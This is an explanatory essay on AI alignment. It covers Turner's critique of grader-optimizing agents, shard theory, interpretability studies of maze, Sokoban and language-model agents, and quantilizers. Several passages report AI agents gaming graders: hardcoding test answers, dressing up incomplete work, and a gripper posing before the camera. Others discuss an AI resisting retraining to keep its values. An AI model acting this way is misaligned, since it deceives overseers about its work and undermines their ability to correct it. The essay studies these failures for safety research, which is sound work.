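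When he becomes much smarter, he works out her whole method of judging. He discovers that if he writes a strange series of symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the mother in his head gives a rating of 10 million instead of her usual 8 or 9. He now has no reason to do any schoolwork.

Value-child discards a plan if he expects it to involve slacking off. The symbols don't interest him, because drawing them isn't hard work. As he gets smarter, he tries to keep his present values for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill, though they can still change by accident, as when he sometimes eats more candy than he meant to and ends up liking it a bit too much. Turner doesn't promise that a superintelligent value-child would be safe. The child's values might lead him to do terrible things, but he would not do them by looking for ways to fool a judge.

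The parable makes a large assumption, that the mother can install the value she wants. When a commenter asked how she would do it, Turner answered that some people do care about working hard, so minds of this kind are possible. He suggested giving the boy praise and M&Ms when he works hard, and telling him why. That reasonably answers whether value-child could exist, but not how often such training would produce a boy who cares about something slightly different.

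### The diamond collectors

Turner distinguishes wanting diamonds from wanting a good evaluation of one's diamond plans. He imagines two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white. If either became superintelligent, he would expect them to make diamonds, but he would expect a superintelligent AI that wants high diamond evaluations to make none.

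The collector who loves white diamonds can succeed only by getting some diamonds, whereas the AI can succeed without any. Saying only that the two collectors are closer to each other than the AI is to either hides this difference, Turner thinks. He compares expecting the AI to care about diamonds with making an agent that cares about cows and then being surprised that it doesn't care about diamonds. In his view, a judgment about diamonds isn't even a close proxy for diamonds.

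If this is right, "slightly wrong values" can mean two different things. An AI might value something close to what people value, or it might value someone's judgment of whether it has produced what people value. Turner argues that aiming an AI at that judgment is hopeless, however well the judge understands diamonds.

The example is less reassuring about AI that values something close to the target. Someone who wanted only white diamonds but built a superintelligent collector of pink ones would get nothing they wanted. Similarly, Yudkowsky's mind without boredom values experiences themselves, not anyone's rating of them, yet he still expects it to produce a worthless future. Turner's reason for not aiming an AI at evaluations doesn't show that the outcome would be good if an AI directly valued something slightly different from what we want.

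### Choosing the best of a few plans

Turner does not object to an agent that scores its plans. Someone who thinks of five things to do with their brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun has used a grader, but they want to have fun. Someone else might want only to find the plan that they would rate as the most fun. They would be satisfied with a plan that was no fun at all, as long as thinking about it tricked them into rating it highly.

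Turner tests the distinction with two stories about a man called Bill. In the first, Bill finds the windows of his workshop broken and his diamonds gone. He considers calling the police, spends a few seconds on other ideas, and drops a line of thought that seems unlikely to help. He judges his options throughout, but he wants the diamonds back. In the second, Bill wants only to believe that he has diamonds, so he studies psychology and neuroscience to get better at deluding himself. Turner counts Bill as a grader-optimizer only in the second story.

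Value-child's first morning at school shows how an agent can plan without maximizing evaluations of its plans. When his friends start talking about the video game Fortnite, he predicts that if he stays with them he will daydream about the game in math class. He looks for an excuse to leave, asks another boy about a homework problem, and walks away. He has noticed a threat to something he cares about and dealt with it, without searching for the plan that would earn the highest possible mark for diligence. Turner attributes such decisions to learned influences that he calls *shards*.

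According to a commenter on Turner's work, any agent that compares plans has some part that grades them, but it is a grader-optimizer only if its picture of the world also includes that grader and it is trying to bring about a high grade. Turner found nothing in this to disagree with.

The two kinds of agent also have different reasons to search. Among the 10,000 plans in the earlier example, a grader-optimizer wants the one that scores 50 but is worth −1,000, so it should examine the whole list. Now take an agent that wants true value, knows that one of the scores is disastrously wrong, and has no way to tell which. If it draws n plans at random and takes the top scorer, it can expect to get roughly

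10n/(n + 1) − n/10,

as long as n is small compared with 10,000. The first part is the average value of the best of n sound plans. The second part is there because each extra plan brings a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000. The agent does best by drawing just nine plans, which gives it about 8.1 on average. If it draws 100, the average falls slightly below zero.

Turner makes the same point without numbers. He expects an agent that can reflect on its own thinking to foresee that an exhaustive search would find a plan that fools it, and to search differently. To foresee this, the agent must suspect that its scores contain errors. An agent that sincerely wants diamonds but trusts its estimates completely and compares every possible plan will choose the disastrous plan as surely as a grader-optimizer would, and Turner warns against building such an agent too.

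He also objects that the actor and the grader work against each other. AI safety researchers have a rule, the *non-adversarial principle*, that developers should not run a computation that searches for ways to harm them, even if they expect to stop it. At best, they waste computing power. Developers who build a grader-optimizer spend resources on a search for ways to fool the grader, and then spend more on making the grader harder to fool.

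### How sure Turner is, and what he exempts

Turner is about 95 percent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90 percent confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. Both figures are his personal judgments. In a related essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

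Checking a plan tends to be easier than inventing one, so people often hope that the grader will have an advantage over the actor. Turner replies that checking stops being easier when the actor knows how the grader works and designs the plan to get past it. He doesn't think it helps to make both smarter together, since a smarter actor also understands the grader better.

One reader suggested training many graders from different starting points and choosing plans that all of them rate highly. Turner answered that the actor would still be trying to trick all of them, which is true but doesn't show that it would succeed. A second evaluator was enough to rule out the worst of the 10,000 plans, as long as it didn't make the same mistake as the first. The reader suspected that a superintelligence could get around the graders anyway.

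Graders are still easy to fool. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), AI agents often write the expected answers into their code to pass automated tests, or exploit flaws in the tests, and they reason explicitly about fooling the grader. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that seem to try to make sloppy or incomplete work look good, mostly on harder tasks. Turner's forecast would lead us to expect this from today's graders. But such behaviour doesn't prove that a model wants high grades, so OpenAI tests whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader changes what it does.

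In one of the exceptions Turner allows, a grader gives a score of 1 to sitting on a particular chair and chewing bubble gum in one exact way, and 0 to everything else. An AI could safely maximize that score, because the grader makes no judgments that the AI could exploit. But the AI would only do something that people had already specified in full. Turner objects to AI that searches all real-world plans for one that people want but couldn't have specified themselves. He accepts that some graders might be safe even then, but doesn't expect anyone to find them.

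Turner is also less worried when the AI has very few actions to choose from. Some researchers have proposed *approval-directed* agents, which take whichever action an overseer would approve of most. If such an agent has four possible actions at each step, there are about a trillion possible 20-step plans, but the overseer only has to judge four actions at a time. Turner thinks fooling the grader should then be a fairly mild problem, although the agent could have other faults. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find paragraphs that manipulate the overseer.

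### Are better graders enough?

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, suspected that Turner was really objecting to simple graders, which never learn, judge plans only by their consequences, and have to grade an enormous range of strange plans. A better grader could keep learning, and could mark a plan down for seeming sketchy, whatever its expected results. It might store a billion patterns with a grade for each and score a new plan by a weighted average over them, so losing a few patterns would make no noticeable difference.

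After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. In December 2022 he added that grader optimization means the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor optimizes. The critique therefore doesn't apply to an AI that uses one of Byrnes's graders to help it pursue something else. It still applies to an actor that optimizes only for a high score from the billion patterns, though that actor might have to search much harder for a plan they score too highly.

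Byrnes made a second point, which the new definition doesn't answer. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds. A grader-optimizer pursues whatever its grader counts as diamonds, and an AI that values diamonds pursues whatever it counts as diamonds itself. Either may differ from what the programmer means by diamonds. When the AI finds an unusual way to make what it calls diamonds, it thinks the idea is brilliant, but the programmer considers it a loophole. Byrnes says this conflict only seems to disappear because the description leaves out the programmer.

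Turner responded to a similar argument with an example about coffee. If a child likes mocha and a parent likes latte, the child is not searching for drinks that the parent will overrate or dislike. Turner accepts that an AI that values paperclips would keep choosing plans that are bad for people, but he attributes the harm to the AI taking resources people need, not to errors in an evaluation. The distinction is fair, but people would be harmed either way, so this part of Byrnes's objection still stands.

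### Does every useful agent optimize against a grader?

Jeremy Gillen, who has proposed AI that optimizes only part of the way, wrote that any useful agent must do something equivalent to optimizing against an internal grader, and that Turner had offered no concrete alternative. Turner replied that planning free time to have fun is different from looking for the plan that seems most fun, and pointed to the story of value-child. Gillen said he had misunderstood and agreed to remove the paragraph, but thought he probably still didn't understand what a grader-optimizer was.

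Turner wrote a rough program for an AI that values diamonds. The AI starts with an empty plan, thinks of five possible changes, keeps a change if it predicts the change will lead to more diamonds, and then looks for further improvements. Rohin Shah understandably asked why this AI was not a grader-optimizer, since the changes seemed to serve only to raise the predicted number of diamonds.

Turner answered that it matters where the suggested changes come from. An AI shaped by rewards for making diamonds will tend to suggest better ways of making diamonds, while one shaped by rewards for getting a high number out of a diamond-counting program will tend to suggest studying the program for weaknesses. He admitted he was still somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the line.

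Gillen's claim is wrong about motives, because an agent can use scores without wanting high ones, but it is stronger as a claim about mechanism. Turner's program improves a plan by repeatedly raising its score, so it can still reach a plan that scores high only because the evaluation is mistaken. The risk depends on how far the program raises the score and how strange its suggestions are, not on whether we call it a grader-optimizer.

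### People fool themselves

People seem to be the best evidence that an agent can have values without trying to exploit its own judgment. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of alignment proposals on LessWrong, thinks they are also evidence that such an agent can still go badly wrong. People don't compare every possible plan, yet they invent crazy ideologies, join cults, and do things they later regret.

Turner replied that in most of these cases, people are misled by others who shape ideas to win converts. Dai answered that many such ideas come from people who are honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does. It could then come across dangerous ideas at least as often, especially in areas where nobody has experience.

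Small risks also add up. If an AI makes a thousand decisions, each time drawing only ten plans from a fresh list of 10,000 of the same kind, it has about a 63 percent chance of picking at least one disaster.

A reader known as tailcalled gave Turner a case in which value-child makes a fatal mistake without anyone deceiving him. The boy reads some popular neuroscience and concludes that brain surgery would make him more hardworking. He asks a friend to operate, and dies. Turner agreed that value-child could make a mistake like this. He also told Dai that he now thought dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed. But he maintained that an agent like value-child comes across such errors by accident and would rather avoid them, whereas a grader-optimizer searches for them.

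Both points seem right. Dai's objection holds against anyone who thinks good values are enough to make an AI safe, but Turner doesn't claim that. The objection also doesn't strengthen the case for grader optimization, because a grader-optimizer would face the same accidental errors plus those it sought out.

### What if the values are slightly wrong?

Shah's main objection is that a useful AI has to come up with plans far better than random ones, so something must select those plans very strongly, however the AI works inside. This is true even though a realistic agent compares only two or three plans, because whatever produced those plans must already have done much of the selecting. Shah thinks that sticking to plans much like ones people have already tried would improve safety for a while, but eventually people will want new ones.

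A small error in how plans are selected may lead to bad plans. The error can lie in a grader-optimizer's grader or in the values that value-child's mother gave him. Shah objects that Turner assumes a flawed grader but a successful mother. The mother might instead have produced "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work, and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

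The same thing could happen with diamonds. During training, an AI might put a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and developers who thought the diamonds were real might reward it. It would then learn to value pictures of diamonds. Or it might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, make diamonds while the developers were watching, and later fill the universe with clear quartz.

Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. A student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school. Shah worries that the AI will end up loving the wrong thing and will then use all its abilities to get it, but never claimed that every imperfection is fatal. An AI could lose some of the habits that make up its love of diamonds and still make diamonds.

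Charles Foster, who took Turner's side, argued that the grader approach requires more to go right. Developers have to produce both an actor that wants high grades and a grader it can't fool. With an agent like value-child, they only have to make it want the right thing. Shah thought this counted one difficulty twice. Developers instil values by rewarding good behaviour, so they need to be able to tell good plans from bad ones. If they can do that reliably enough, they already have a robust grader.

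Shah called this argument loose and mentioned a way it could fail. Perhaps developers who had solved 80 percent of the problem of judging plans could instil good values, while building a grader for a determined actor would require solving more than 99 percent of it. This seems to be the best case for Turner's approach. A grader used only in training has to judge what a half-trained AI happens to do, whereas one that the finished AI is trying to satisfy has to judge the cleverest plan that AI will ever devise. The advantage is real only if the values that training produces stay the same as the AI becomes more capable, and Shah doubts that this happens automatically. He thinks several people he can imagine would destroy themselves if they could edit their own brains.

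Graders also have an advantage over Turner's approach. Suppose the developers can't decide whether diamonds or sapphires are better. A grader can give its highest mark to a plan that helps them find out. Under Turner's approach, they have to choose before they train the AI to value one or the other, and an AI that protects its values may not let them retrain it if they change their minds.

By the end of their exchange, Foster agreed that it was not obvious which approach was better, though he still preferred to give the AI values of its own. By Turner's account, he and Shah disagreed about how hard it would be to put the intended values into an AI. Shah thought it would be hard, and Turner thought it would be moderately hard or hard. Shah's objection therefore still stands, and of the four it matters most for value fragility, because the AI that fills the universe with quartz never tries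 to fool a grader.

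## The case that learned values are many context-dependent influences

Turner's argument against grader-optimizers leaves open how an AI would get its own values and what they would look like inside it. In 2022 he and Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher, proposed an answer called *shard theory*. A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some situations. According to the theory, reward builds up many shards, one situation at a time, and an agent's values are just these shards acting together.

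Pope and Turner's usual example is a baby tasting juice. The sugar triggers reward in the brain, and the reward strengthens whatever led up to the sip, such as noticing the bottle and reaching for it. This forms a juice-shard, which attaches to the baby's idea of juice as the baby learns more, and then begins to affect planning. If remembering where the juice is has led to juice before, the shard tends to bring up that memory when it is useful. The baby also has shards for toys and for the company of adults. Each shard influences planning in its own way, and the baby acts on the plan that results from their combined influence.

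### What reward changes

The theory rests on a claim about reinforcement learning that Turner puts as "reward is not the optimization target". One common family of training methods, called policy gradients, changes a model after each action like this:

θ ← θ + α Ψₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and the arrow means that the expression on the right replaces their old values. At step t, the model was in situation sₜ and took action aₜ, to which it had given the probability πθ(aₜ | sₜ). The term starting with ∇θ is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. Ψₜ measures how good the outcome was, and α sets the size of the step. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a positive Ψₜ makes the action more likely in future and a negative one less likely.

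Reward affects the model only through Ψₜ, which multiplies the change. Nothing in the formula makes reward a goal for the model. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* compares the training score to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the finished statue. Turner first described reward as strengthening the computations that came before it, but corrected this a few months later because an update can also create new computations.

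Turner would test whether an agent has reward as its goal by checking whether it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, and the robot eventually learns what the button does. Turner expects it to leave the button alone, because its decisions come from influences that concern trash, and pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of clearing trash. Gandhi has the same reason to refuse the pill. If the training room has blue walls, the robot sees blue every time it earns a reward, but nobody expects it to end up pursuing blue walls.

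Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't show that training will produce agents that want high reward, because training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain square, and that square is the only red one, training selects just as strongly for reaching red squares.

Ruthenis, who defended wrapper-minds, thinks that varied training would separate these possibilities. Any stand-in for reward, such as redness, will fail to match reward in some environment. An agent that relies on stand-ins will then score badly, and training will correct it until it pursues reward itself. A commenter replied that an agent with some other goal could work out what earned reward and do that for as long as necessary, so training would not change its goal. The commenter also suspected that the argument was circular, since any training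 that failed to produce a reward-pursuer could be dismissed as not varied enough. Ruthenis accepted that the agent would probably end up aimed at a stand-in, but maintained that an agent facing unfamiliar situations needs something that generates new habits and overrules old ones. That seems right, and if a trained agent develops a single evaluator at all, the mechanism that generates and overrules habits is a likely place for it.

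Turner has also narrowed his claim. In 2023 he restricted it to policy-gradient methods that don't themselves use a model of the world to plan. A critic objected that even this is too broad, because such a method can produce a network that has learned to plan. In 2025 Turner wrote that he had overlooked that language models may already think about reward when reinforcement learning starts, because they have first learned from huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen those thoughts.

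### A value with no score to maximize

Turner describes what it might be like, mechanically, to value candy. A person has a few thousand small rules, three of which are:

- If candy is in the middle of the visual field, grab it.
- If hunger is above 50, blood sugar is low, and the plan being considered could lead to candy, make getting candy a subgoal.
- If someone says "candy" and hunger is above 20, salivate.

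Somebody who lost the third rule would still value candy, and so would somebody whose mouth watered at a hunger level of 14 or at the word "sweets". In the earlier example of the 10,000 plans, a single wrong score made a maximizer choose a disaster, but the person can lose many of these rules and still collect candy.

Turner calls it a "type error" to talk about literally maximizing a value made of such rules. The rules take in a situation and put out an action or a push towards one. They don't assign numbers to futures, so there is no score to maximize. A scientist could search for whatever makes the person's candy rules fire as hard as possible, but would probably find a bizarre stimulus rather than a future full of candy.

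A value can also fail badly in one context without ruining the agent's life. Turner imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this about himself and isn't already there, his other values will lead him to stay away from the house and try to change. This defence depends on his knowing about the problem, so it is weaker against a fault that has never appeared.

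Suppose the baby's juice-shard pushes it towards the bottle with a strength of 4, and its company-shard pushes it towards a smiling aunt with a strength of 3. The situation determines how much weight each push gets.

| Situation | Weight of juice-shard | Weight of company-shard | Total for bottle | Total for aunt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty, bottle in view | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | Bottle |
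| Not thirsty, aunt smiling | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Aunt |

The baby always takes the option with the higher total, so the total is a score of sorts. But the highest total in the table is 4, and the baby gets it only when thirsty. An agent that wanted high totals would try to become thirsty. The baby has no such drive, because the totals only determine what it does in the situation it is already in. As Shah pointed out, we could still invent a utility function that fits everything the baby does, but we couldn't conclude from that fit that the baby is looking for ways to raise its utility.

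Small errors do little damage here. If training had given the juice-shard a strength of 3.5 instead of 4, neither choice would change. But if the juice-shard wrongly favored a bottle of bleach with a strength of 100, the bleach would have the highest total in both situations (100 and 25), and the agent would choose it each time. So having many shards doesn't by itself protect an agent from a badly overrated option.

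### Would the shards settle on one goal?

An agent like the baby undermines its own efforts. It crawls towards the aunt, sees the bottle, turns round, and may reach neither. Wei Dai asked whether a shard-based agent would eventually become an expected utility maximizer, either through a compromise among its shards or because some of them came to dominate the rest.

Turner agreed that many agents would adopt a utility function, for much the same reason that Alice and the werewolf might merge. If an agent with one shard for dogs and one for diamonds daydreams about dogs while at work, it ends up with less of both. Given time and the ability to change itself, it may well adopt a utility function to avoid this waste.

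But he doesn't think this revives the old danger. The agent uses its existing values to choose the utility function, and would reject one that it foresaw would lead to a universe tiled half with dog-like squiggles and half with diamond-like ones. It also has no reason to put much effort into becoming consistent about situations it never expects to face, which fits Bales's conclusion that the pressure for consistency is strongest in common situations.

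Dai still had three worries. An AI's shards might lead it to adopt a bad utility function by mistake. They might lead it to adopt one that suited the AI but not people. Or competition might force the AI to become more of a maximizer before it was ready. The first worry is central to the fragility argument, which is about consequences that nobody foresaw. An AI whose shards steer it away from every utility function with foreseeably terrible results can still adopt one whose terrible results it hasn't foreseen. The second worry is at least as serious, because a compromise among the shards can include only what those shards respond to. If none of them responds to whether anyone is conscious, the compromise won't take that into account.

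A takeover could happen without any bargaining. Suppose a person has a health-shard that plans ahead and a candy-shard that only reacts. The health-shard leads the person home by a street with no candy shop. The candy-shard then rarely activates, earns no reward, and gradually loses influence. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who summarized the theory in late 2022, counts this among its main claims. So shard theory itself predicts that the influences that plan ahead will end up in control. It is a theory of where an agent's values come from, and is compatible with the agent later becoming a maximizer.

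### What the theory can predict

Chan admired the project's ambition but complained that nobody had precisely defined a shard or said how to find one in a network. Without that, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

Pope and Turner also hope to learn which rewards, given in which order, lead to which values, so that developers can work backwards from the values they want. Chan thinks this will be difficult. He trained four small networks to do a kind of addition, using the same data and settings but different random starting points. Three used four frequencies to do the addition and one used three, while an earlier network had used five. If chance affects how a network learns to add, it presumably also affects what an AI learns to value. A defender could reply that a difference in method may not matter, just as someone can stop salivating at candy and still value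 it. But to use that reply, defenders need to specify in advance which differences matter.

Most of the evidence for shard theory comes from people. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* points out that humans are the only generally intelligent minds known to have developed values compatible with human life. Humans didn't develop those values by learning to satisfy a flawless grader. If the theory is right, the brain rewards fairly simple things, and people come to care about their friends and dogs in the process.

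One objection is that political attitudes and many other traits are partly inherited, so genes may shape values more directly than the theory allows. Turner replied that mathematical ability is heritable too, although the genome is unlikely to encode mathematics. Genes might affect how well certain parts of the brain learn. This is plausible, but it would make people a less useful guide to AI, because AI systems don't inherit those influences on learning.

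Another reader suspected that people learn to cooperate because they grow up among others who are about as powerful and can punish them for bad behaviour, and that a far more capable AI would have no such peers. Turner answered that what matters is which behaviour gets strengthened, and another defender added that developers control an AI's rewards far more completely than anyone controls a child's. However, developers can only reward what they see. In one well-known case, a robot gripper being trained to pick up an object learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it seemed to be holding the object.

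Turner later said he had grown tired of the debate, partly because he hadn't confirmed that real systems develop several context-dependent shards. He turned to experiments instead.

### One network with two destinations

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million parameters that finds its way through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top-right corner instead.

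The group took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split, and tried to predict which way the network would go. They based each prediction on three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. Their predictions were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese."

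The straight-line distance to the cheese affected where the network went even after the group allowed for the number of steps. This is odd behaviour for an agent that compares the lengths of routes, since it can't walk through walls. It looks more as if nearby cheese sets off cheese-seeking, as shard theory would predict. But the network's having two destinations is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single fixed score that weighed closeness to the cheese against closeness to the corner would also send it to different places in different mazes.

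About halfway through the network, the group found eleven channels, out of 128, that track where the cheese is. (A channel is a grid of numbers laid over the maze.) They replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place.

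Mini and colleagues could also steer the network by hand. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage of the computation to a high value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network must track it too.

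The channels encode a location that the network tends to approach, but they don't score possible routes, so none of this amounts to a single evaluator. However, the researchers were looking for where the network represents the cheese, so they could have missed an evaluator elsewhere.

### Learning to plan without a planner

Other networks also look ahead. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues reported that the chess network Leela represents good future moves while choosing its present one. More recent work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, explains in much more detail how a network can plan. Sokoban is a good test of planning because the player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

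In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered a network trained to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning alone, with no built-in planning program. Earlier research had strongly suggested that the network plans. For instance, it solves 4.7 percent more levels if it processes the starting position ten times before it moves.

The network keeps its plan in channels laid over the board, most of which correspond to a direction. If the "right" channel for boxes is highly active at a square, a box that reaches it will get pushed to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues sorted the network's 96 channels by hand and found 59 that hold parts of such paths. When they stopped these 59 from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent,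 while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent. Editing the channels for box and agent movements made the network choose a different move 88 percent of the time.

The network plans by starting short stretches of path at the boxes and targets. Its learned connections then extend each stretch one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, the wall produces negative values, which the same connections carry back along the path. This erases its last few steps and leaves room for another route. Where two stretches conflict, the more active one suppresses the other.

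The researchers used this understanding to improve the network. It had been trained only on ten-by-ten boards, but when they multiplied the strength of the path-lengthening connections by 1.4, it could maintain longer paths and solved a forty-by-forty level. They found the same kinds of channels and connections in four more networks trained from different starting points.

This supports the critic who told Turner that simple reward training can produce a planner. But the planner doesn't compare complete plans, as the AI in the classic picture does. The activity levels act as scores because they decide which stretch of path survives, but each one applies to a single direction at a single square. The network also outputs an overall estimate of future reward, because its training method requires one, and computes it from the same final layer as its next move. But the network puts a path together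 using the local scores.

Sokoban has only one goal, so the network has no conflicting values to reconcile. The network may still be a useful warning for both sides, because training can produce an effective search without a central evaluator that compares whole plans, and a system built entirely of small local influences can still pursue one goal very competently.

### A language model and a useless key

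Researchers have since looked for goals inside language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square, one move at a time. They ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, which came in five sizes from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and ranged from no walls to a full maze.

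On the smallest grids, 97.3 percent of the model's moves were the best available, compared with 78.7 percent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the model had to fetch a key and open a door on the way, it reached the goal in all 100 runs.

Then Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 percent of them, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. If so, the association behaves a lot like a shard. It becomes active when the model sees a key, and it slightly diverts the model from a goal it otherwise pursues competently.

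They trained small separate networks, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. One probe, trained to reconstruct the map, identified about 75 percent of the squares correctly. Even on the largest grids, its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average. About 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model often goes wrong because it represents the grid inaccurately. This evidence is tentative, though, because the model's moves overall fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, so the probe must have missed some of the information the model had about the grid.

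Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time from activity recorded just before the model started to reason, and 66.5 percent of the time from activity recorded just after it finished. The probe predicted the first five moves exactly in only 7.3 percent of cases, though random guessing would do so in about 0.1 percent. The model therefore seems to have a rough plan before it reasons, and to use reasoning mainly to refine its next move.

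These probes recovered a rough map and a rough route, but nothing that compares possible routes by a single score. It isn't certain that the model uses the information the probes recovered. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place, and the model's choices changed only when they did this at every layer at once. In the maze network, by contrast, editing one number was often enough to change where it went.

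## Optimizing only part of the way

Even if a capable AI ranks its plans with an evaluator that has undiscovered errors, developers could limit how strongly the evaluator's scores affect which plan is chosen. Researchers call this soft optimization. They hope moderate selection will capture most of the value of good plans while leaving disastrous plans nearly as rare as they would be without selection.

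### Picking at random from the top tenth

The best-known design is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, introduced in 2015. It starts from a *base distribution*, a spread of ordinary behaviour that people trust, such as the actions a person might take in some situation, weighted by how likely each one is. The quantilizer sorts these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its base probability. With q at 100 percent it copies the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer.

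Suppose the base distribution gives each of the 10,000 plans in the example the same probability. A quantilizer with q at 10 percent then chooses among the 1,000 top-scoring plans, which are the disastrous plan and 999 plans worth between 9 and 10.

| Rule | How often it picks the bad plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1 in 10,000 | 4.9 |
| q = 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 7.3 |
| q = 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 8.5 |
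| q = 1% | 1 in 100 | −0.15 |
| Maximizer | Always | −1,000 |

Most of the benefit comes early. Going from 10 percent to 1 percent improves the good plans by less than half a point on average, but makes the bad plan ten times as likely.

Taylor proved that this kind of trade-off holds in general. Let D(a) be the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The top fraction has a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer has to divide each probability in it by q to make them add up to 1. It gives every other action a probability of zero. For every action, therefore,

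Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that the score leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a), which is never negative, and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's work, gives this limit as 10 times for q at 10 percent and 100 times for q at 1 percent. In the example, the bad plan's hidden cost is 1,050 points, the amount by which its score exceeds its value. The expected hidden cost is 0.105 points for random choice and 1.05 points for the quantilizer with q at 10 percent, exactly ten times as much.

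Developers only have to believe that ordinary behaviour rarely incurs the hidden costs, without knowing what those costs are or which actions carry them. *When to use quantilization* gives the reason for this belief: teachers may forget to mention some possible failures in their instructions, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

Taylor also showed that no other rule offers a better trade-off between score and worst-case harm. If a rule makes some action 50 times as likely, and all the hidden harm lies in that action, the expected harm rises 50-fold. The worst case therefore depends on the largest such increase. For a given limit on that increase, an AI gets the highest expected score by raising the probability of the highest-scoring actions to the limit and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

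### Where the guarantee runs out

The proof covers unscored harms but not unscored benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if the unscored part of an action's value can be hugely positive or hugely negative, only copying the base distribution has a guarantee. Ordinary behaviour might look acceptable on average because a few actions do a great deal of unscored good, and a quantilizer could exclude those actions.

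Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the designer wants a simulated hopping robot to stay up and move forward but scores it on how far it leans forward, so a maximizer learns to fall over. Quantilizers did better than maximizers in all three games. They clearly improved on imitating the human demonstrations only with the hopping robot, at q = 1 percent. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including a pinball game, the only one of the three to which Taylor's guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of recorded games, 380 for pinball, so they only approximated the behaviour that the proof describes.

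The guarantee also weakens when an AI makes many decisions in a row. If a harmful project takes five unusual steps, each with a base probability of 1 percent, ordinary behaviour would complete it once in ten billion tries. A quantilizer with q at 10 percent could take each step 10 percent of the time, and so complete the project once in 100,000 tries. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the method's known weaknesses. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient way to compute the result, but it relies on the assumption that costs are independent. The five-step project seems to violate that assumption, because no step does any harm without the others.

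### Setting the limit from what is known

Taylor's guarantee does not determine what q should be. Alex Turner and Garrett Baker, arguing against grader-optimizers, asked how to choose q, where the base distribution would come from, and whether the top fraction would contain any plans that make real diamonds. Jeremy Gillen, who thought they had dismissed quantilizers too quickly, answered that the base distribution should imitate people and that q should depend on how reliable the evaluator is known to be.

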